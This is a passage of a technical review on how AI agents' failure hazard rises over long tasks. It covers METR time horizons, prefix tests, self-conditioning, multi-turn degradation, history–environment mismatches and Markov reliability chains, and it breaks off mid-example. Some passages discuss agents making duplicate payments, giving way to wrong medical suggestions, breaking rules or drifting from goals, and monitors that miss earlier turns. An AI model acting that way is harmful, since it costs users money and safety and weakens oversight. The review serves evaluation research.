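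So assuming independence makes an agent look less consistent than it is, and it also makes repeated attacks look more likely to succeed than they are. If the example's tasks were intrusions and an attacker could try each one ten times, independence would give a 99.8% chance that at least one attempt works. The true figure is 88%, because all ten attempts fail on 23% of the hard targets. Both errors are on the cautious side for a safety evaluator. An evaluator would err in the other direction by treating ten clean runs of one task as ten pieces of evidence about tasks in general.

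Nguyen and Fithian grouped METR's runs by agent and task and found that in 83% of the groups, all runs succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and succeeded with the probability that the standard curve assigns to the task's length. But this unanimity doesn't prove that tasks differ in difficulty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists a shared prompt template and cached results as other possible causes, and an outage that hits all runs launched together could also produce it. An evaluator who mistakes such an outage for difficulty will overestimate $k$. In an example by Zhao with a true $k$ of 2, a leftover correlation of 0.1 between runs raises the estimate to 2.7.

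### The prefix assumption

Even a perfect estimate of $k$ describes the hazard within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be as a complete task. METR's data cannot directly confirm this *prefix assumption*, because each task in the suite has only one length.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 60% of twenty-step tasks. Under the prefix assumption, it gets through the first ten steps of a twenty-step task 90% of the time, so it must complete the last ten in only 67% of the runs that reach them. The hazard then rises steeply, with $k=2.3$. But perhaps twenty-step tasks are harder from the start, and the agent completes each half it begins 77% of the time, with a constant hazard throughout the task. Both cases produce the same success rates, but a supervisor who can watch only half of each twenty-step run should watch the second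 half if the hazard rises, and has no reason to prefer either half if it is constant.

Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. Let $P(s\mid c)$ be the probability that the first $s$ steps of a $c$-step task are all correct. End-of-task results reveal only $P(c\mid c)$, one value for each length. If these values fall as $c$ grows, a single survival curve always fits them. A hypothetical agent that follows this curve on every task satisfies the prefix assumption, because it treats every short task as the beginning of a longer one. It also has the same success rate as the real agent at every length, so no statistical method can tell the two apart from final outcomes alone.

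End-of-task results can sometimes refute the prefix assumption. Under this assumption, lengthening a task can only lower its success probability, so a higher success rate on longer tasks would refute it. Repeated runs can refute it even when average success rates are equal. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the other half, but solves every 48-step task half of the time. The average is 50% at both lengths, which under the assumption would require the same spread of success probabilities at both. Running each task twice would show that the spreads differ, because both runs would succeed 50% of the time at 24 steps and 25% at 48. But if longer tasks just have harder beginnings, success falls more steeply with length and the results usually stay compatible with the assumption.

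To test whether the first steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, an evaluator needs to use tasks that share those steps and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. In the paired version, the agent attempts each instance several times at each of two lengths. If the shared steps are equally hard at both lengths, the difference between the lengths in the number of runs that get them right is as likely to be positive as negative. Zhao randomly flips the signs of these differences many times and checks how often the average is at least as large as the one observed. The test is exact if all runs are independent given the instance.

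### Four experiments on a checkable task

Zhao ran this test on two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The prompt gives a starting value $x_0$ and two lists of coefficients, and the model has to report every value of

$$x_k=a_k x_{k-1}+b_k.$$

All values are between 0 and 9, so each step is easy and a program can check it. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same starting value and coefficients. Each of the four preregistered experiments used 100 new instances and ran each one eight times at each length. The outcome was the share of runs with all the shared steps correct, so the experiments measured accuracy, not harm.

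| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Loss on the shared steps, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

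In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, and 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. Accuracy on those first 24 steps was lower in the longer task for 65 instances, higher for 17 and equal for 18. The prefix assumption failed in every experiment, always in the direction that makes results from short tests too optimistic.

The loss came late in the steps that short and long tasks share. In the replication with recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did as well on the first six steps of long tasks as on those of short ones, so an evaluator who compared only those steps would have missed the problem. On steps 19 to 24, its failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

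A longer task here has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to report more values. To separate these effects, Zhao added versions that supplied 48-entry lists but asked for only the first 24 values. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. This exceeds the total loss of 9.5 points because an added sentence telling the model to stop at 24 seems to have helped a little. Asking for more values lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points lost, or 54%, and asking for more values accounted for another 11.4. Some of that 11.4 may come from runs that gave no readable answer, which Zhao counted as failures. But even if all 69 such runs at length 96 had been right on the shared steps, the total loss would still be at least 22.8 points.

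The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than a long software project adds to an agent's. They also lengthened the model's output by 42%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or keeping track of longer reasoning.

Zhao recorded every step, so the experiments also show, without the prefix assumption, what happens within a run. If the average hazard never increased during a 48-step task, the probability of completing all 48 steps would be at least the average square of the probability of completing the first 24. In the pilot, it was 49.5 points below that minimum. In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, which allows the same comparison at 48 and 96 steps, it was 13.2 points below. So for at least some instances, the hazard was higher in the second half of the task than in the first.

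Extrapolating to longer tasks can produce very large errors. An evaluator who measured 87% success on the pilot's 24-step tasks and assumed a constant hazard would predict 76% at 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the runs got all 48 steps right. Part of this difference arises because the long task was harder from the start, and much of the rest because the hazard rose as the task went on.

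Final outcomes reflect both the rise during a task and the extra difficulty of longer tasks, but the two-run method treats all of it as a rise during the task. With this method, Zhao estimated $k$ at 5.2 from final outcomes in the temperature-1 replication and at 3.6 from checkpoints within the 48-step runs.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct $x_{24}$, its failure rate returned to that of short tasks. This suggests breaking up long tasks and checking the result at each break. But doing so requires a correct intermediate value, which is often unavailable outside synthetic tasks. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of shorter lists from the effect of removing the model's earlier reasoning.

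It is unclear how far the result applies to agents, because the tasks involved no tools and took one form, and both models are much weaker than current ones. But the experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly even when a program generates long and short tasks with identical first steps. METR's one-hour and ten-hour tasks are different tasks, so there is less reason to expect their beginnings to be equally hard.

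### METR's data with repeated runs

Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's public results from the original and the enlarged suite. For each agent, Zhao fitted the single-run curve and then found how far it has to slide along the axis to match the rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed. Reading the result as the shape of a hazard within tasks requires that:

- runs are independent given the task;
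- the spread of difficulty is the same at all task lengths;
- the single-run curve is log-logistic;
- the number of runs per task, and the exclusion of runs that crashed, are unrelated to how hard the task is in a way that varies with length;
- the prefix assumption holds.

Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard under these conditions. Across 626 combinations of agent and analysis settings, the 95% interval for $k$ was never entirely below 1. The hazard may still decline, since many of the intervals include values above and below 1.

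The agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes showed some evidence of a rising hazard. The table shows how many of them have an interval entirely above 1.

| Analysis | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
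| Only tasks with estimated human times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

Pairing runs from different batches guards against faults shared by runs that started together. For Opus 4.6, this pairing widened the interval for $k$ from 1.1–3.4 to 0.95–3.6, which no longer rules out a constant hazard ($k = 1$). Zhao also tested for extra agreement within batches and found none, but the test would usually miss a correlation of 0.1.

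The result depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times. In the enlarged suite, no agent's interval for $k$ lies entirely above 1 if the analysis keeps only the tasks that people were timed completing. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also fell. The median $k$ across agents was about 1.5 for the whole suite, 1.3 for tasks with measured times and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times, although the last figure covers fewer agents. Because the median is lower in both groups than in the whole suite, combining them may have produced part of the rise. Zhao lists errors in the human times and the changing mix of tasks as possible explanations, but doesn't choose between them.

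The flat stretch in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes casts further doubt on two of the conditions. The single-run curve is not log-logistic over that range. METR's 30-minute tasks may also be easier per minute than its two-minute ones, which would mean that the spread of difficulty changes with length. That is more plausible than the stretch describing what happens within tasks, since an agent that survived the first two minutes would then face almost no risk for the next 28. Zhao tried a version without the log-logistic assumption, but its intervals were too wide to be informative.

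Even if the rise in hazard is real, it may not happen within runs. Zhao reports that Alfredo Merlet Echavarría analyzed the same data and found that the 50% horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. A single constant hazard for all tasks would make it four times shorter, and a factor of 2.4 corresponds to $k\approx 1.6$. But $k$ would have the same value if the hazard were constant within every task and grew with the task's length to the power 0.6, so that a task ten times as long was four times as risky per minute from the start. METR's data fit this explanation and a hazard that rises within runs equally well.

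The two explanations place the risk at different points, which matters for safety. If the hazard rises during a run, limiting the run's length or starting fresh partway through reduces it. If longer assignments are riskier from the first minute, a time limit leaves that risk in place, and evaluators have to assign the full-length task even to test its opening. The two explanations would be hard to separate for harmful acts as well.

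### Early failures in long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, which brings their results closer to showing where long runs go wrong. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fall into four groups by estimated human time, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours, and each task has three to six subtasks, ordered from simplest to hardest. With a standard agent loop, the average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

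Failures before the end of the first subtask became much more common as tasks got longer. They rose from 1% of runs on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Khanal and colleagues call this "a direct fingerprint of positive inter-step error correlation". In their view, an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it, so success falls faster with length than it would if errors were independent.

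But positive correlation has the opposite effect on the chance of a flawless run if the accuracy of each step stays the same. For any sequence of $T$ steps,

$$P(\text{all succeed})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds}\mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded}).$$

If errors persist, an agent that has made none so far is less likely than average to be confused, so its chance of succeeding at the next step is at least as high as the overall accuracy for that step. The chance of a flawless run is the product of these chances, so it is at least as high as it would be if errors were independent. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time. With independent errors, 35% of runs are flawless. If instead the agent is confused in 10% of runs and fails every step in those runs but none in the others, 90% of runs are flawless. Both cases average one error per run, but persistence concentrates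 the errors in fewer runs.

Khanal and colleagues conclude the opposite in an appendix. They correctly show that correlation raises the variance of the number of failed steps, but then state that it lowers the chance of having no failures. This doesn't follow, because a larger variance can mean more runs with many failures and also more runs with none. For the ten perfectly correlated steps, their formula caps the chance of a flawless run at 0.6%, while the true chance is 90%.

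Persistence matters when an agent could otherwise repair its mistakes, because a mistake it never revisits is fatal. But the success rate falls faster than exponentially with task length only if the chance of a fatal mistake grows during the run or from one task to the next.

The early failures suggest that long tasks are harder from the start. If the first subtask were equally hard in short and long tasks, agents would fail it equally often, however strongly their later errors were correlated, because later errors cannot affect it. One short software task is to repair a single faulty line, while a long one is to add login protection to four parts of a web application. The first subtask of the long one may involve more files and steps. The study's limits on runs may also contribute to the early failures. It stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or kept repeating the same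 action, and larger tasks could reach the token limit sooner.

The evidence also doesn't clearly show that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Khanal and colleagues treat their 30-to-120-minute tasks as about four times as long as their shortest ones, so they predict a success rate equal to the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, the prediction is 33% and the observed rate was 22%. But applying the same rule to their other results gives a prediction below the observed rate for eight of the ten models, though some of these gaps are within the noise. For DeepSeek V3, for example, the prediction is 74% and the observed rate was 85%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, because when the short-task success rate $p$ varies with difficulty, the average of $p^4$ is at least the fourth power of the average $p$.

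Human completion time is also a poor measure of length for some of these tasks. Scores with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where a task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent just four to eight tool calls. If long document tasks take hardly more steps than short ones, the small drop in scores is weak evidence of how well agents perform over many steps.

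The study ran each agent three times on every task, so its data could help separate the explanations. If the early failures occur mostly in the same tasks in all three runs, those tasks are probably hard for that agent from the start. If they are scattered across tasks, something that varies from run to run is responsible. A cleaner test would add subtasks to a short task, leave the first one unchanged, and compare how often the agent completes it with and without the additions.

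The answer affects the remedy that Khanal and colleagues recommend most strongly, which is to split long tasks into short ones and restart the agent at each boundary. They estimate that this would raise Qwen3 30B's success rate on the longest tasks from 34% to its short-task rate of 76%. But every segment has to succeed, so with four independent segments the rate would be $0.758^4$, or 33%, which is no improvement. For DeepSeek V3, the same calculation gives 74%, less than the 80% the model achieved without splitting. Splitting helps only if the segments are easier than ordinary short tasks, or if someone checks each segment and has the agent repeat any that fail.

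## How a run's own history changes later behavior

Zhao showed that the hazard can rise within a run but not why. The context may have grown too long, the later steps may be harder, or the agent's earlier actions may influence what it does next. These causes look the same in a success curve. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (the latter in the Claude Code tool) scored only about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Any of the three causes could produce that decline. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool, so the software around a model matters too.

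If later steps are simply harder, behavior can still be Markov, provided that the state records the kind of step. For a step $x$ and two histories $a$ and $b$ that lead to it, memorylessness requires

$$P(\text{error}\mid x,a)=P(\text{error}\mid x,b).$$

Experimenters can test this directly, because they can write a model's history themselves. The two histories are different states if the state is the whole context, as it is for Zekri and colleagues. The test concerns the coarser states that evaluators use. Each suspected cause needs its own comparison:

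| Suspected cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Amount of error-free history | The step |
| Harder later steps | Kind of step | Its position in the run and the history before it |
| Content of past actions | Errors in the history | The step, its position and the length of the history |

### Errors planted in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total. The new total depends only on the old total and the new word, so the task itself is Markov. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

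The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, about half of its runs would have reached 69 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

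To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which suggests that a longer context reduces accuracy, although totals also tend to reach three digits by then, so the additions may be slightly harder. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even though the step, its position and the number of past turns were the same. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it arises because language models learn to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

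Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so scale largely removed the effect of length on this task. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors in their history rose.

Models trained to reason before answering did much better. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed rather than to continue the text plausibly, or that it may help that the software deletes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

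Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, because fewer of its old mistakes remained in the context. This works because the task is Markov, so the model needs nothing from the deleted turns. If an agent had learned at turn 3 which files it must not touch, deleting that turn would remove the restriction too. *LEAD* (2026), which studies long algorithmic puzzles, finds that isolating individual reasoning steps improves reliability more than shortening the context does.

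Planted errors may affect a model differently from its own errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models were trained to correct artificial mistakes, the skill carried over poorly to their own. Even when models caught their own mistake, they often repeated it. The running-sum experiment therefore shows that past errors can affect later behavior, but the effect could be larger or smaller in natural runs.

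Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures on realistic tasks from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is much weaker because nobody changed the histories, so an agent could have repeated a mistake simply because it faced the same difficulty again.

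### Self-conditioning and the first error

Self-conditioning affects how many errors follow the first one. It cannot raise the hazard of the first error, because the run's history does not yet contain any errors for the model to condition on.

Suppose an agent errs with probability 1% at each step until its first mistake, and with probability 5% at each step after that. It gets through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, the same as if the rate were always 1%, but its expected number of errors is 2.5 instead of 1. An evaluator who ran ten-step tests would see 0.12 errors per run on average and, assuming a constant rate, would predict 12 errors in 1,000 steps, when the expected number is 46.

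Whether self-conditioning matters for safety depends on the harm being measured. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the chance that an agent ever leaks a password. If only an earlier leak makes another more likely, self-conditioning changes the expected number of leaks but not the chance of at least one. But if small lapses, such as skipping a confirmation, also make a leak more likely, the risk of a first leak rises as lapses accumulate. An evaluator who records only leaks would see the hazard rise without having the data to explain it.

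### Scoring each part of a step

The hazard can also rise in only one part of a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning before its answers. Each record contained a code, two numbers and a random token. The model had to number the record, copy the code in capitals, add the two numbers and copy the token, or instead report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. The model's own answers stayed in its context. Serval scored each component separately in 20 runs and repeated the runs on a second machine.

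The hazard of a first duplicate-recognition error rose after step 200, from 0.0019 to 0.011 on the first machine and from 0.0016 to 0.011 on the second. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% of steps on the first machine, though the data don't rule out a doubling.

A survival curve makes the sixfold rise in hazard hard to see, because the curve would keep falling even if the hazard were constant. In duplicate recognition, 7 of the 20 runs made their first error before step 200 and 12 did so after it, which is less than twice as many. But only 13 runs were left at step 200, and most of them soon dropped out. The rise shows up when errors are divided by the steps at risk in each period, since the first 7 errors occurred over 3,713 steps and the other 12 over only 1,063.

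Counting all kinds of error together hides it even more. Most runs contain an early slip, such as one wrong letter in a code, and would drop out of the curve at that point. On the first machine, only 385 of the 4,000 steps after step 200 came from runs that were still error-free.

Serval's counts of all duplicate-recognition errors on the first machine, including those after a run's first, show what changed:

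| Error | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a repeat from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed a repeat from 150 steps earlier | none occurred | 20 of 80 |
| Missed a repeat from 300 steps earlier | none occurred | 8 of 80 |
| Reported a new code as a duplicate | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

Part of the rise in errors comes from harder steps. A record cannot repeat a code from 300 steps earlier until the run is that long, and repeats at the two long distances account for 28 of the 71 late errors. The model did no worse late in the run on repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier. But false alarms account for another 39 late errors, and the kind of step on which they occur stays the same throughout the run. They may have become more common because the context was longer or because there were more old codes to confuse with new ones. The experiment doesn't separate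 these explanations, since both the context and the number of old codes grow with every record. Padding the context without adding codes would separate them.

To test whether earlier mistakes caused the rise, Serval also counted only steps with no previous error of any kind. The hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 early steps to 5 in 385 late steps on the first machine, and by a similar amount on the second. Self-conditioning cannot explain this rise, but ten late errors are weak evidence, and the late steps still include the long-distance repeats.

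The previously stable counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval put irrelevant text before each record, while the effect on copying and adding was too small to detect. Length alone cannot explain the failures, because the text made the prompt only 14% longer at step 100 and the undisturbed runs reached much longer prompts without a counter error. In a related test, the model carried a corrupted count forward without correcting it. A list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate-recognition errors but made the counter fail in every run. A memory tool can therefore improve one component while damaging another, which a single success rate would not show.

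If an agent used duplicate recognition to avoid paying invoices twice, a short test would underestimate the risk of double payment. Extrapolating from the hazard in the first 200 steps gives a 53% chance of at least one recognition error in 400 steps, but 19 of the 20 runs contained one. After step 173, the hazard was about 8 times lower for the larger 14-billion-parameter model and 28 times lower for the 32-billion one.

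*ASIWorld* (2026), which describes a survival simulation for agents, reports that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They did worse when they had to apply details from documentation they had read much earlier, with no error message to prompt them. A test that always returns an error message would miss this weakness.

### Conversations that reveal a task in pieces

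Users rarely state everything they want at once in conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. For example, in a math problem about the profit on a house, the purchase price, the repair costs and the gain in value arrive in separate messages. By the last turn, the model has the same information as in the original problem.

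Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given in full. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The conversations were not especially long either, since all the tasks fit within 20,000 tokens and most within 8,000. The researchers found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own first answers.

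The loss was mostly in consistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of ten scores. The 90th percentile fell by 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain this gap, because it is between runs of the same task. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points, because small differences early in a conversation grow as it continues.

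OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, lost about as much performance here as the other models, even though reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task. Every message in that task is complete, so a model can work out the answer afresh. When a conversation leaves out requirements, a reasoning model can still commit to a wrong guess. Laban and colleagues observed that reasoning models wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

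The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models and found that accuracy fell by up to 33%. In some models, the loss on Python tasks was only 10% to 20%. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in conversation as they would if given the complete instruction at once. These models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, so the loss is not inherent in language models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the root cause is a gap between what users intend and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of capability.

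The comparison between one message and several doesn't show why the model does worse with several. It may do worse because the information arrives in pieces, or because its own earlier replies mislead it. To separate these explanations, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the same six kinds of task.

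Removing the models' own earlier replies raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. Splitting the instruction had lowered scores by about 19 points on average, so on balance the replies account for roughly a seventh of that loss. The effect varied widely across tasks and models. Without the replies, scores rose by 22 points on tasks that require calls to other software but fell by 13 points on coding, perhaps because earlier drafts of the code were useful. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower without its replies.

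The gains did not come from shortening the context. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the original reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the reply's length raised them by 6.8. Li and colleagues matched word counts rather than token counts, so the control is not exact, but it is the comparison needed to separate the effect of content from that of length.

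They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. On average, 32% of these edits improved the final answer, 11% worsened it and 58% changed nothing. Some of the improvement must come from rerunning a bad conversation, but in a control with Qwen3-14B, editing a reply raised scores by 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation unedited. The effect of an edit was almost unrelated to how far the reply was from the end. A model of behavior or a safety monitor that uses only the last few turns would therefore miss influential replies.

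### When the history and the world disagree

In the running-sum task, correcting the history removes the error completely, because the error exists nowhere else. An agent's error can also persist in a file or database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task, restored the exact state of the environment, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

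One test used 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. Pakhomov and colleagues left the wrong value in the grid and counted how many of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries the new agent got right:

| History the agent received | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note without useful information | 50.6% |
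| Original plus a note with the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten, as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The environment was the same in all four cases, so its state alone does not determine what the agent does next. The rewritten history contained the correct value and no visible mistake, yet it led to worse results than the original. Part of the loss arose because an agent that believes an entry is finished has no reason to return to it, but most of the loss fell on other entries. The true note and the rewritten action differ in apparent source as well as truth, since the note looks like a message from the user and the action looks like the agent's own. Most runs used all 24 steps allowed, but the gap between the two edits was already present after six.

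The second test varied the environment as well. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then kept or undid the change, and made the history show either success or failure. The table shows how often the agent completed the whole task.

| | Change present | Change undone |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 49% | 28% |
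| History reports failure | 38% | 45% |

Agents did best when the history was true, whether the change had succeeded or failed. Testing six more models brought the total to eight, and the pattern held in six of the eight at 97.5% confidence. A similar comparison in the grid task gave a much weaker result. Differences in wording between the two AppWorld messages may explain part of the effect, since only the failure message stated outright that no data had changed.

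Some dependence on history is reasonable here, because an agent's history is evidence about what the database contains. The experiment doesn't show that the agent would be non-Markov if the state included both the transcript and the environment. But evaluators who record only one of them will miss cases where the two disagree. These cases also arise without editing. In the grid task, agents said they were finished in 1,074 of 1,350 original runs, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong value whose entry was confirmed in the agent's log.

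A mismatch between an agent's history and its environment can cause damage. When a database change had already added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs with a false failure message, compared with 4% of runs with a true success message. If the row were a bank transfer, the agent would have paid twice. Software that shortens or repairs an agent's history could create the same mismatch, so evaluators should test such software in an environment where the effects of the agent's mistakes remain.

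### Giving way under pressure

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, and a model that becomes less accurate doesn't necessarily become more harmful. In medical advice, accuracy bears more directly on safety. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on three clinical benchmarks, presenting the possible answers over several messages instead of all at once. Accuracy and the tendency to withhold an answer when the suggestions were wrong fell by up to 30% on average, and by as much as 65% in some models. Models that had first declined to answer later accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. A single-message test would overstate how well such a model resists a patient's wrong guess. However, the comparison changes how the choices are presented, so it doesn't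 isolate the influence of the model's own replies.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured persistence under temptation. In 84,540 runs modeled on the marshmallow test for children, an agent could take one marshmallow at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two. Agents took the early reward in 17.6% of runs. The hazard, meaning the chance that an agent still waiting would take the marshmallow at a given step, was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% over the rest. An evaluator who assumed that the hazard stayed at its first-step level would predict that agents wait to the end in 28% of runs, but they did so in 82%.

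The hazard's shape differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise from about step 14, so a test that stopped at step 10 would miss their later risk. The groups are not sharply defined, since Bogdanov and colleagues describe Qwen3-235B as nearly flat in one place and as having an early peak in another.

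The early peak depended heavily on the roles assigned in the prompts. At a given step, agents told to act as a child had 8.7 times the odds of taking the reward that agents told to act as an adult had, and removing the roles flattened the peak. Much of the fall in the overall hazard may therefore come from agents with impatient roles taking the reward and leaving the sample early, as hard tasks do in a mixed test suite when they fail, rather than from agents becoming more patient.

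The late rise also doesn't show that history affects behavior. Each prompt states how many minutes have passed, so an agent may respond to the clock rather than to its own record of waiting. Its behavior would then be Markov but not time-homogeneous. Giving agents different histories at the same minute would distinguish these explanations. The agents were also allowed to take the marshmallow, so these runs measure persistence rather than obedience to a rule.

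The running-sum design could measure how earlier rule violations affect an agent's obedience. An experimenter would plant small violations in one history, leave a second history of the same length clean, and give the agent the same opportunity to break a rule after each. The same design would test inherited goal drift by using histories in which an earlier agent has already strayed from its goal.

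## Markov chains with permanent success and failure states

A constant-hazard model cannot represent recovery, because its only state before failure is "has not failed yet". Real agents run into errors and often carry on. A Markov chain can represent this with separate states for working and for being in trouble, plus two absorbing states, one for success and one for failure. Kemeny and Snell worked out the algebra of such chains, and software engineers have used it since 1980 to estimate the reliability of programs. In April 2026, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presented TraceToChain, a method that applies this algebra to agent logs and adds checks on whether the chain fits. Like most evidence on recovery, it concerns task success rather than harm.

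### From logs to a chain

TraceToChain starts by describing every logged step with a list of features, such as the tool used, whether the step was a retry and which error code came back. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state. The transition probabilities come from counting. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times state $j$ followed state $i$, $c_i$ is the total number of departures from $i$ (including steps that stay in $i$), and there are $m$ temporary states, the estimate is

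$$\hat q_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

Because of the added 1, a transition that doesn't occur in the logs still gets a nonzero probability. The denominator includes a 2 because there are two absorbing states.

Let $Q$ be the matrix of transition probabilities among the temporary states, and let $R_\oplus$ list each state's probability of moving directly to success. The entries of $Q^t$ give the chance of being in each temporary state after $t$ steps. Adding these up over all $t$ gives the expected number of steps in each state:

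$$N=I+Q+Q^2+\dots=(I-Q)^{-1}.$$

The probability of eventual success is then $NR_\oplus$, and the probability of success within $d$ steps is $(I-Q^d)NR_\oplus$. Both are vectors with one entry for each starting state. The sum that defines $N$ converges only if every run eventually ends, which TraceToChain assumes.

### An agent that can recover

Suppose an agent has two temporary states with these transition probabilities:

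| From | To working | To error | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Error | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

Then

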